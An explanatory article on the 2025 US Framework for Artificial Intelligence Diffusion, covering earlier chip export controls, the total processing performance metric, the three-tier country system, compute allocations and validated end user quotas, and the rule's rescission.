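# The 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule: Chip Access in Exchange for Limits on AI Development

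## Export controls on AI chips before 2025, and what a trade of access for restraint consists of

The Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was a United States regulation on the export of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, published it on 15 January 2025, five days before the Biden administration left office. Until then, sellers of advanced AI chips had needed a US licence to export to about 40 countries. The rule extended that requirement to the whole world but eased it for companies and governments that accepted conditions, including limits on training the most advanced models. In May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the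 rule, and BIS never enforced it.

The rule centred on trading access to computing power for limits on AI development. The United States could offer that trade only because of the export controls it had built up since 2022.

### Why chips are a point of control

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a very large body of data. Running the model means using those weights to compute a response to a user's request. Both require more multiplication and addition than ordinary processors can do in a reasonable time, so developers link thousands of specialised chips in data centers. These chips are among the few inputs to AI that a government can count, because someone has to make, ship, house and power them, while an algorithm or a file of weights can be sent across a border in seconds.

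Few companies make AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build.

A control on goods leaving American ports would miss much of the chip trade, because many chips are made abroad. US law addresses this with the foreign direct product rule, which covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a plant whose key equipment comes from such technology. Advanced chip plants everywhere use American tools and design software, so in practice the rule covers almost every advanced chip. The Diffusion Rule later took the same approach to certain foreign-produced AI items derived from US technology, according to Cassidy Levy's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*.

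The burden of these controls falls on the foundry, the factory that makes chips to another company's design. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries on its list of restricted companies. Foundries anywhere then needed a BIS licence before sending them the chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), an order from a Chinese company for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (fast memory stacked beside the processor) is a warning sign that the foundry must resolve before shipping.

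This kind of power lasts only while buyers have no other supplier. After the first round of controls, a member of Congress passed on to BIS a constituent's prediction that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and meant to keep them as focused as possible. The same concern applies to any attempt to trade access for promises, since a buyer with a second supplier has little reason to promise anything.

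In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two sets of reasons for controlling where AI chips go. Citing US intelligence and homeland-security assessments, it argued that advanced models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. It also argued that the same models could bring large economic and social benefits when held by "validated entities operating under secure conditions." Because it believed both, BIS set conditions on exports instead of trying to stop them.

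### Licences, exceptions and presumptions

An export licence is permission from BIS to export a specific item to a specific buyer for a specific use. The exporter must apply for it and wait for a decision. A licence exception is a standing permission in the regulations that anyone can use without applying, provided the shipment meets its terms.

Some exceptions fall between the two. In 2023 BIS created one, called Notified Advanced Computing, for weaker data center chips and for powerful chips meant for other uses, such as gaming. An exporter who wants to send these chips to China or another arms-embargoed country files a notice, and US agencies have 25 calendar days to object. If they do not, the exporter may ship the chips, provided that they are not going to a military user.

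When an export needs a licence, the regulations also state how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review the application. A presumption of approval means BIS expects to grant the licence unless it finds a reason not to, while a presumption of denial means it expects to refuse unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. Case-by-case review has no stated presumption. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Even under a presumption of approval, an applicant has to file and wait, and BIS can still refuse.

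### Total processing performance

To decide which chips need a licence, and later how many a country could have, BIS needed a unit. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP), which the 2023 rule defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The basic step in AI arithmetic is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate for these steps, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately on their data sheets. Bit length is the size of the input numbers. If a chip has several processing units, their TPPs are added together.

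Nvidia rates the main server version of its H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Halving that gives a MacTOPS of about 494.7, and 2 × 494.7 × 16 is roughly 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast, at about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 is again roughly 15,800. Multiplying by bit length cancels the apparent gain from using smaller numbers. If the results for different bit lengths differ, the highest one counts.

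Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high, for calculations in which the chip skips over zeros, but BIS's formula counts only "dense" arithmetic, in which nothing is skipped. A TechCrunch calculation, cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), provides a rough check on the result. It equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s, or 16,000 TPP each.

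The 2023 threshold for the strictest category of chip was a TPP of 4,800, and an H100 has more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also qualifies if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of its advanced circuitry in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from many small chips that are each below the 4,800 threshold.

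TPP has no term for memory or for the speed at which chips exchange data, though both matter a good deal in practice. Its advantage is that it can be summed across chips. A thousand H100s come to about 15.8 million TPP whether they sit in one building or ten, and this allowed BIS to set a ceiling for an entire country in 2025.

### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

On 7 October 2022, BIS imposed the first broad controls, aimed at China. It restricted advanced chips, computers containing them, supercomputers, and the equipment for making advanced chips. Its stated purpose was to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance. The controls took effect before the public could comment. When companies later complained about this, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts.

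The 2022 controls took into account how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions with slower links for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced that criterion with total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which brought those versions under control. It also extended the licence requirements for advanced chips to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 in the export regulations, which cover countries that raise national security or missile technology concerns and countries under US arms embargoes. Countries that were also in A:5 or A:6, the groups for closer partners, stayed exempt.

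Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the resulting number at about 40 countries. They included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS applied a presumption of denial to the arms-embargoed group and Macau. It applied a presumption of approval to the remaining countries, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

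Most of the world was not subject to the licence requirement. An exporter needed no licence to send H100s to an ordinary buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and Legal 500 reports that this remained so until November 2026.

The 2023 rule also required a licence for chips sent anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. BIS said this was to stop such companies from setting up servers abroad to train their models.

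BIS had earlier advised that the export regulations do not cover the service of only providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to its customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the position of Chinese customers who rented chips in third countries as less settled than that of Chinese buyers. At the end of 2024, a data center owner in Malaysia could buy as many advanced chips as it could pay for, and the United States had no general way to set conditions on how they were used.

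### What a trade of access for restraint consists of

The controls of 2022 and 2023 sorted buyers mainly by who and where they were, so a buyer could do little to improve its access to chips. The Diffusion Rule gave buyers a way to do so. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarises the rule's aim as access for those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations".

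In a full access-for-restraint bargain, one side supplies a technology and the other accepts limits on what it develops with that technology. The bargain has five parts: what the supplier provides, what the recipient gives up, who makes the promise, how compliance is checked, and what happens after a breach.

Civil nuclear trade is a clear example of exchanging access for restraint. In a 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates gained access to American nuclear-power technology and agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, since both can also lead to a bomb. The Emirati government made the promise, and international inspectors check that it is kept. If it is broken, the United States may end cooperation and demand back what it supplied.

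A supplier of AI chips may offer the chips themselves or only a faster way to get them. Chips are hard to take back once delivered, so the supplier's leverage comes mostly from future shipments. In return, the recipient may agree to guard its data centers against theft or report who uses them. These conditions protect the technology from third parties but leave the recipient free to develop whatever it likes. A promise not to train models above a certain size is restraint in the full sense. The 2025 rule contained both kinds of condition, and whether it should be called a bargain depends on how much it limited development.

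Either a company or a government can promise restraint. A company's promise can bind only its own facilities, while a government can bind everyone on its territory but may change its mind or lose an election. According to the White House fact sheet on the rule, companies could earn a trusted status by meeting security standards, and governments could double their countries' chip caps by aligning their export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States.

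Some promises are easier to check than others. An inspector can count the chips in a data center, but finding out what they compute requires access to records or software that owners may not want to share. The penalty for a breach has to outweigh what the recipient gained by cheating, and the supplier has to be willing to impose it, even on a good customer.

### The rule's dates

BIS gave exporters 120 days to prepare, and a year for three of the security requirements, but the licence exceptions were available immediately. It cited transparency, saying companies needed time to study the rule and comment on it. This was a notable change from the stockpiling argument of 2023. The delay also left the next administration free to drop the rule before anyone had to comply.

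BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but formally removing it took much longer. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted at the time that the text remained in the regulations unchanged. The resulting uncertainty lasted a year or more. On 31 May 2026 BIS had to confirm that its 2023 licence requirement for companies from arms-embargoed countries still applied wherever they operated, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

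- 13 January 2025: the White House released the rule, which formally took effect the same day.
- 15 January 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, as 90 FR 4544.
- 13 May 2025: the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and that enforcement officials had orders not to apply it, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).
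- 15 May 2025: the date on which exporters would have had to begin complying with most of the rule.
- 19 November 2026: a new BIS rule on remote access to chips took effect and removed most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations. It kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, gives the citation.

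## How the rule sorted countries into three groups

The 2023 controls had left most countries free of licence requirements. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS required a licence for every country, including allies, and then exempted the buyers it considered low-risk. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) describes this as a move from controls centred on China to a system that determined who could import chips, how many, where, and under what security conditions. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, restricting everyone first gave BIS leverage over data center companies, which then needed an exemption.

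The names Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3 come from the press. In the regulations, Tier 1 is a list of named places, Tier 3 is Country Group D:5 (the countries under US arms embargoes) plus Macau, and Tier 2 is everywhere else.

### What each tier meant for a buyer

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company based in one of these places could receive chips in any of them without a licence, under a new licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization.

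Sales to the 18 partners were covered by an exception that came with conditions. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes these sales as free of restrictions, but the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) description of the partners' access as "essentially unrestricted" is more accurate. The owner of the chips had to sign a one-time certification promising not to pass them to a company based or located outside Tier 1, and not to rent them to such a company for training the most advanced models, unless BIS agreed. Once a buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the exporter also had to send the certification to BIS. If a sale to Tier 1 did not fit the exception, the exporter could still apply for a licence, with a presumption of approval.

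Tier 2 covered about 120 countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). Buyers there could receive small orders without a licence. For larger orders, the exporter had to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which would presume approval until the country had used up its allocation, a ceiling on total computing power for 2025 to 2027. After that, BIS would refuse. A company could avoid the country's ceiling by becoming a validated end user (VEU), a data center owner that BIS had approved in advance to receive chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS said this arrangement would let companies in Tier 2 develop any model "short of the frontier".

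Tier 3 included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept the existing controls on these countries and their companies, including the presumption of denial.

### Headquarters as well as location

A company could use the exception only if its data center, its headquarters and the headquarters of its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) were all in Tier 1 countries.

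The 2023 headquarters test covered only companies from Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. In 2025 BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was required. If BIS had looked only at location, any such company could have opened an office in Germany and ordered from there. Although the reports were about Chinese companies, the Diffusion Rule extended the test to companies from every country outside Tier 1, including Poland and India.

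The table shows how the two tests combined for orders too large for the small-order exception.

| Company and ultimate parent based in | Data center in Tier 1 | Data center in Tier 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tier 1 | No licence, after certification | Licence, or universal or national VEU status |
| Tier 2 | Licence, or national VEU status | Licence, or national VEU status |
| Tier 3 | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

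A Polish cloud company that wanted to put 5,000 H100s in a Frankfurt data center would need a licence, while a German company could buy the same chips without one. Setting up a German subsidiary would not help the Polish company, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent would still be in Poland.

A company based in Poland could apply for a licence to receive chips in Germany, but it would have had trouble predicting the answer. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the regulatory text, which has two clauses that fit the case. BIS would presume approval for any export to a Tier 1 destination, such as Germany, but it would also apply a country allocation to any buyer based outside Tier 1, such as a Polish company. BIS planned to count chips by destination country, so the allocation clause seems to imply a ceiling for Germany, which needed no ceiling for its own companies.

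The Polish company could also apply for national VEU status, which covered one country at a time. One paragraph of the rule makes a Tier 2 company eligible only if its own government has an arrangement with the United States, while another mentions assurances from the government of the country where the data center would stand. For this company, the relevant government could be Poland's, Germany's or both. Its simplest option might have been to rent computing power from a German owner, whose certification allowed this for anything except training the most advanced models.

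Suppose an American company wants to put 5,000 H100s in a data center in Malaysia. Malaysia is outside Tier 1, so the company cannot use the Tier 1 exception. But it can apply for universal VEU status, a single authorisation to build in many countries that BIS reserved for companies based in Tier 1. The company would have to limit how much of its computing power it placed abroad, with no more than 7 percent in any one country outside Tier 1. A Polish company with identical security could not get this status, because Poland was outside Tier 1, and would have to apply again for each new country.

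If the American company had no VEU status, it would need a licence, and the two clauses would overlap again. As a Tier 1 company it would qualify for a presumption of approval, but because it was in Malaysia, that country's allocation would also apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* states that chips BIS licensed to a company without VEU status would count against the host country's allocation, while chips for a validated company would not. The American company would therefore have competed with Malaysian buyers for the same limited supply. The guidance does not state whether BIS would have granted the licence once that supply ran out, when one clause called for approval and the other for refusal. BIS never had to decide because it never enforced the rule.

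### The criteria for Tier 1

In its explanatory preamble to the regulations, BIS gives two criteria for Tier 1. The government must have measures in place to stop advanced technology from being diverted to buyers who could not lawfully obtain it. The country must also have an "ecosystem" that leads companies to use advanced AI in ways that serve the security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners.

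BIS did not word the ecosystem criterion consistently. A few pages later, in discussing AI models, the preamble gives the same list of countries but refers to uses with significant economic benefits and does not mention shared security interests. The White House fact sheet refers to technology ecosystems "aligned with" US interests. In the law firm Arnold & Porter's (2025) paraphrase, the ecosystem only has to be unlikely to threaten US national security. These are quite different standards. For example, Portugal's AI industry probably poses no threat to the United States, but it is unclear whether it advances American foreign policy.

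Where BIS set out the list, it did not explain why any particular country was on it or off it. The only way to test the criteria is to compare them with the list.

**The European Union.** The rule put ten of the 27 member states in Tier 1 and left out the rest, including Poland and Portugal. All 27 apply the same EU regulation on exports of dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses), so on paper Portugal has the same measures against diversion as Spain, which was in Tier 1. But national authorities issue the licences and enforce the law. Some may do this better than others, and BIS may have split the member states for that reason. Alignment does not explain the split either, since Poland and Portugal are members of NATO and Ireland, which was in Tier 1, is not.

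The split also divided the EU's single market, where most dual-use goods move between member states without a licence. A German owner that had signed the Tier 1 certification could not have sold its chips to a Polish company without asking BIS. Rhodium Group describes the effect as a fracturing of the single market. BIS could reply that free movement was the problem, since chips could leave the EU through the member state with the weakest enforcement. That would be a reason to restrict resale within the EU, but not evidence that enforcement in Poland or Portugal was weak.

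Switzerland and Israel were left out of the top group, although neither obviously lacks an AI ecosystem. Both have strong AI research, and Nvidia designs some of its networking hardware in Israel. Switzerland's neutrality might have counted against it on alignment, but Ireland is also militarily neutral and was in the top group. Israel is one of the closest US security partners. BIS may have been concerned about technology ties between Israel and China, but it did not say so when it set out the list.

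The diversion criterion explains more about the placement of India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Singapore and the Emirates are trading hubs through which large quantities of electronics pass to other countries. India has long-standing trade and military ties with Russia, a Tier 3 country. The rule changed more for Singapore and India than for the Emirates, where buyers already needed licences.

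BIS could have used its existing ranking of partners. Under the export regulations, governments in Country Group A:5 are eligible for the broadest version of an exception for sensitive goods, and those in Country Group A:6 are eligible for a narrower version. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and India were in A:5, while Israel and Singapore were in A:6. Taiwan was also in A:6, and so ranked below Poland, but BIS put it in Tier 1.

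Tier 1 may partly have reflected which countries mattered to the chip supply chain. Taiwan and the Netherlands are home to TSMC and ASML, and Japan, South Korea and Germany supply other essential equipment and parts. The United States needed these governments' cooperation to keep chipmaking technology from China. This is a guess, and it does not explain why New Zealand was in Tier 1. BIS may also have relied on intelligence about enforcement that it could not publish. The stated criteria explain the placement of the Emirates reasonably well, and perhaps that of Singapore, but not that of Portugal or Switzerland.

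### Whether a country could move up

Under the rule, a company in a Tier 2 country could seek greater access to chips by applying for national VEU status, for which BIS published detailed requirements.

The rule offered governments less. If a Tier 2 government gave the United States suitable assurances that it would protect advanced chips, BIS could put the country on a separate list in the regulations and raise its allocation to as much as double. The country would remain in Tier 2, so its companies would still need licences and could not get universal VEU status, and BIS would refuse applications once the larger allocation ran out.

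Neither the country lists nor the licensing provisions attached to them set out a way to move from Tier 2 to Tier 1. BIS could have added a country at any time by amending the regulations, and an excluded government could have argued its case in the public comments, which were open until 15 May 2025. But BIS gave no application procedure or timetable, and it did not promise to admit countries that met the criteria. It wrote in the preamble that the listed countries have anti-diversion measures and suitable ecosystems, without saying that every country with both would be listed. BIS committed to reviewing the allocations annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, but made no similar commitment for the tiers.

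The second list was empty when BIS published the rule. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the regulations checked on 28 July 2025, shows that list still empty and the Tier 1 list unchanged. This is weak evidence about what governments would have agreed to, because BIS announced only four months after publishing the rule that it would not enforce it, and governments then had little reason to sign anything.

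The lack of a clear route into Tier 1 matters because concessions are difficult to make. Suppose Portugal were considering stricter checks on the resale of chips. It would have to write new rules, pay inspectors and perhaps offend trading partners. If it knew that the checks would bring it into Tier 1, it could judge whether they were worth the trouble. Under the rule, it could expect at most a larger allocation, and it could not tell whether the checks would bring it any closer to Tier 1. A government in that position has good reason to do just enough to get the larger allocation, or to lobby Washington instead.

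Keeping the criteria vague could be justified in several ways. A published checklist encourages governments to pass the required laws and then not enforce them. BIS would also have found it awkward to refuse a country that met every item on paper but that US intelligence agencies distrusted. And a government that does not know what it must do to be admitted may offer more than it needs to, but only if it believes admission is possible. The published rule gave governments little reason to believe that, though an informal assurance from US officials might have persuaded them.

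### Trust and commitment

A supplier can sort countries by trust, giving the best access to those whose past conduct, institutions and alliances make misuse unlikely, or by commitment, giving the best access to those that accept certain limits. The two methods differ in what a country would have to do to change groups. If the supplier sorts by commitment, the country knows which limits it would have to accept and can decide whether better access is worth it. If the supplier sorts by trust, the country may have to behave well for years before the supplier notices, or wait for its foreign relations to change.

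In its public summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule offered access to those willing to accept security measures. That describes the VEU programme fairly well, although where a company was headquartered still determined which kind of status it could seek. It also fits the second list, where a government's assurances would earn a larger allocation. It does not fit Tier 1, because BIS put 18 partners there on its own assessment and the licence exception required no new promises from their governments. Their companies had to sign the certification, which was mostly about keeping chips and computing power away from others.

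Sorting countries by trust is a sensible way to prevent chips from being diverted to China. A government's enforcement record is probably a better guide to that risk than a new promise, and asking Japan or the Netherlands for new assurances might have gained little.

The three-tier system works much less well as a way of obtaining restraint in AI development. The Tier 1 exception did not limit the size of the model that a French or Japanese company could train at home for its own use. Yet several Tier 1 countries had the money, engineers and chip access to train very advanced models, while most Tier 2 countries did not. BIS therefore asked for the least restraint from the countries it allowed the most chips, and its limits on training applied mostly to countries further from the frontier. The United Arab Emirates had gained access under its 2009 nuclear agreement by making concessions, but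 BIS published no commitments that the country could make to reach Tier 1 under the Diffusion Rule.

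## How much computing power each country and company could receive

BIS set separate limits on a Tier 2 buyer's small orders, licensed orders and purchases as a validated end user (VEU). It expressed the fixed limits in total processing performance (TPP). Most commentators used "H100 equivalents" instead, which are TPP divided by 15,800, the TPP of one H100.

### Small orders

Under a licence exception called Low Processing Performance, one buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, from all sellers combined. In the regulatory text that AGORA reproduces, the buyer is the ultimate parent company, so a company could not have raised its limit by ordering through subsidiaries. The limit reset each January, and a buyer could therefore have received about 5,100 H100s from 2025 through 2027.

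The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described these quantities as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models." The exception required little paperwork. The buyer certified that it was within its limit, the exporter sent BIS a copy of the certification, and shipments of about 200 H100s or more required advance notice. But the exception did not cover sales through distributors, so a university that bought its servers from a local reseller would have needed a licence even for a few chips.

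BIS did not limit how many buyers in one country could use the exception. Thirty unrelated companies could together have imported 51,000 H100s in a year. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that this is more than the country's whole three-year allocation, and that none of it would have counted against that allocation. The certificates would have given BIS a chance to notice such a pattern, but the exception itself contained no way to stop it.

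### The country allocation

For licensed orders, BIS gave every Tier 2 country the same allocation of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same allocation as Malta. BIS doubled the allocation, to about 100,000 H100s, for countries whose governments gave assurances.

A uniform allocation was simple to administer and avoided an argument with each government about what it deserved, but it was far more than some countries would use and far too little for others. Although most of the world's AI data centers were in the United States and other Tier 1 countries, Harithas rejects the argument that the limits therefore affected few places in practice, noting that Malaysia was on course to become the world's third-largest data center country by 2026.

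BIS would presume approval up to the allocation. Beyond that, the regulations prescribed a "policy of denial". On paper, this is stricter than the presumption of denial that applied to China, which an applicant could overcome. BIS did not divide the allocation among a country's buyers, so one large data center could have used all of it and left later applicants with only the small-order exception.

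To stop exporters from reserving part of an allocation for sales they had not made, BIS required a purchase order with each application and generally limited licences to one year. It also promised to publish how much of each country's allocation remained.

### The national VEU schedule

A company with national VEU status had a separate limit in each country where it held that status. These limits rose every quarter until the start of 2027. The table gives BIS's figures and their H100 equivalents.

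| Quarter | Limit per company per country (million TPP) | H100 equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, first | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

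BIS probably chose round numbers of H100 chips first, adding 20,000 per quarter and later 50,000, and then converted them to TPP. Every TPP figure in the schedule is a multiple of 15,825, which is almost exactly the TPP of an H100. *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, gives the same ceilings for the end of 2025, 2026 and 2027.

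These figures limit the total controlled computing power a company could have in the country at that time, not how much it could buy each quarter. A company that had installed 120,000 H100s by the first quarter of 2026 could add 50,000 in the second quarter, for a total of 170,000. The sum of the rows, almost 1.4 million H100s, is more than four times the real maximum. Companies did not lose unused allowance, so one that first obtained VEU status in late 2026 could install 270,000 H100s at once.

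A single validated company could receive more than six times as many chips as BIS would license to all other buyers in its country combined. BIS said it wanted the country allocation to encourage companies to seek VEU status, and this gap gave them a strong reason to.

### Which purchases counted against which limit

The rule set no fixed ceiling on the number of chips a country could host. Validated companies' chips did not count toward the country's allocation, and BIS let several national VEUs operate in the same country, each with its own limit.

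Suppose that at the end of 2025 Malaysia had the following buyers:

- a university with 1,000 H100s, bought under the small-order exception
- a local cloud company with 10,000, bought under licence
- a Singaporean company with 60,000, bought as a national VEU
- an American company with 80,000, bought as a universal VEU

Malaysia would then host 151,000 H100s, about three times its allocation of 50,000. Only the cloud company's 10,000 would count toward that allocation, leaving 40,000 for other licensed buyers. The American company's limit would be a share of its worldwide computing power, not a fixed amount.

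Rhodium Group notes that the country allocation also excluded chips below the control threshold, such as Nvidia's H20. It excluded chips that a manufacturer was storing or building into products under an exception meant to protect supply chains. In Tiers 1 and 2, a separate exception exempted chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers, such as gaming chips, from the allocation.

BIS counted all data center chips in the same way, whatever their owners used them for. A hospital group analysing scans would have used up as much of its country's allocation as a company training a language model with the same number of chips. BIS had argued that the rule would leave the vast majority of AI technology unaffected. In its filed comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) called this "simply incorrect" and objected that the quotas covered mainstream computing products regardless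 of use. The exceptions for gaming chips and small orders weaken that objection, but it is right about large data centers. The same chip can be used to train a model one week and to answer customers' questions the next, so BIS could not have counted only the training chips without monitoring how each data center used them.

BIS left some of the counting rules for countries unclear:

- **Period.** In the preamble, BIS wrote that it would total the licences issued "in a given calendar year", which could suggest a fresh 50,000 H100s each year. The regulatory text has BIS counting cumulatively from 2025, and the preamble itself elsewhere describes 790 million TPP as the maximum for the entire period. The cumulative reading is clearly the better one.
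- **Starting date.** Chips exported before 2025 did not count. An early version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's public guidance had the count starting on 1 January 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's later version moved this to 13 January, the day the rule took effect.
- **Unlicensed imports in early 2025.** Until the compliance date in May, buyers in most Tier 2 countries could still import chips without a licence. The preamble has exports counting from the effective date, but the formula in the regulations adds up only licensed chips. On the formula, a country could have stocked up that spring without using any of its allocation.
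- **Chips no longer in use.** In the preamble, BIS promised to stop counting chips that had failed or that their owners had lost, moved or resold. The regulations repeat this promise for national VEUs but not for countries. A running total of licences would not fall when a chip broke, and BIS did not explain how it would correct the total.

Whether BIS subtracted retired chips from a country's total would have mattered over three years, because owners replace data center chips often. If BIS had subtracted them, a country could have exchanged its H100s for newer models of equal total TPP. If BIS had only added up licences, each replacement would have used more of the allocation, and a country that had reached its limit could not have replaced its chips through licensed purchases.

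### How long a training run would take

TPP measures the speed of chips. Developers usually describe the size of a training run by the total number of operations it uses, and BIS set its threshold for controlled model weights at 10^26 operations. Dividing the size of the run by the speed of the chips gives the time needed:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

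In a large training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so a reasonable assumption for an H100 is 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of its peak rate on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, a cluster of 50,000 H100s performs 2 × 10^19 useful operations per second and completes a run of 10^26 operations in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

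The table repeats the calculation for the other limits and for a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations. That is the published estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025.

| Chips on one run | Corresponding limit | 10^26 operations | 5 × 10^26 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,700 H100s | One buyer's small orders for one year | 4.7 years | 23 years |
| 50,000 H100s | Country allocation | 58 days | 289 days |
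| 100,000 H100s | Doubled country allocation, or national VEU at the end of 2025 | 29 days | 145 days |
| 320,000 H100s | National VEU in 2027 | 9 days | 45 days |

These rough times assume that every chip works on the same run without interruption, but the largest clusters usually lose more time to communication and breakdowns than smaller ones. Training with 8-bit numbers might be nearly twice as fast. Neither adjustment would change the comparison between 1,700 chips and 50,000.

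The small-order limit did what BIS intended. No developer would spend almost five years on one training run, because the model would be obsolete long before it was finished. Even with the 5,100 chips that a buyer could collect over three years, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 19 months.

The country allocation was a much weaker barrier. BIS wrote in January 2025 that the "next generation" of models would be those trained with 10^26 operations, and that they would make dangerous activities significantly easier. A developer given a Tier 2 country's whole allocation could have trained such a model in two months, and could have matched the estimated training compute of Grok 4 in under ten months. The chips would probably have gone to several owners, who would have used many of them to serve customers, making a large training run less likely. But the allocation did not require owners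 to divide the chips or reserve them for other work.

The later quotas for a national VEU hardly restricted runs of this size. They would have begun to matter for a training run ten times as large as Grok 4's. Such a run, at 5 × 10^27 operations, would take about 15 months on 320,000 H100s and nearly eight years on 50,000.

The quotas limited the scale and speed of training but did not forbid any particular model. A developer with too few chips could wait longer, use a more efficient method or train a smaller model. To rule out advanced training at a validated data center in Tier 2, BIS needed a separate condition on how the owner used its chips.

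### Keeping Tier 2 a generation behind

BIS intended the national VEU limits to delay progress in Tier 2, not stop it. It set them to allow clusters "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" the size it expected the most advanced models to need. BIS wanted this delay partly to give people time to understand each generation's risks and develop safeguards before the largest clusters spread around the world.

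This limit delays Tier 2 companies. One that complied could expect to reach the scale of today's leading cluster about a year later, and then move on to the next one. The delay may be very valuable if researchers in the leading countries use the year to discover that a certain kind of model is dangerous and find a defence. If they learn little, the delay adds little safety, because Tier 2 companies still acquire the same capability slightly later.

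The schedule implies a forecast for the size of leading clusters, though the preamble doesn't state one. If the limit at the end of 2025 was a year behind, BIS must have thought that about 100,000 H100s were enough for a leading cluster at the end of 2024. That was a good estimate, since xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis had about that many by then. By the same reasoning, BIS expected a leading cluster to have about 270,000 H100s at the end of 2025 and only 320,000 during 2026.

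The 2027 limit looks far too low. BIS wrote that leading developers were increasing the scale of their models "by several multiples each year", but it set the 2027 limit only 19 percent higher than the one for the end of 2026. It may have been cautious about forecasting so far ahead, or it may have wanted the gap to widen.

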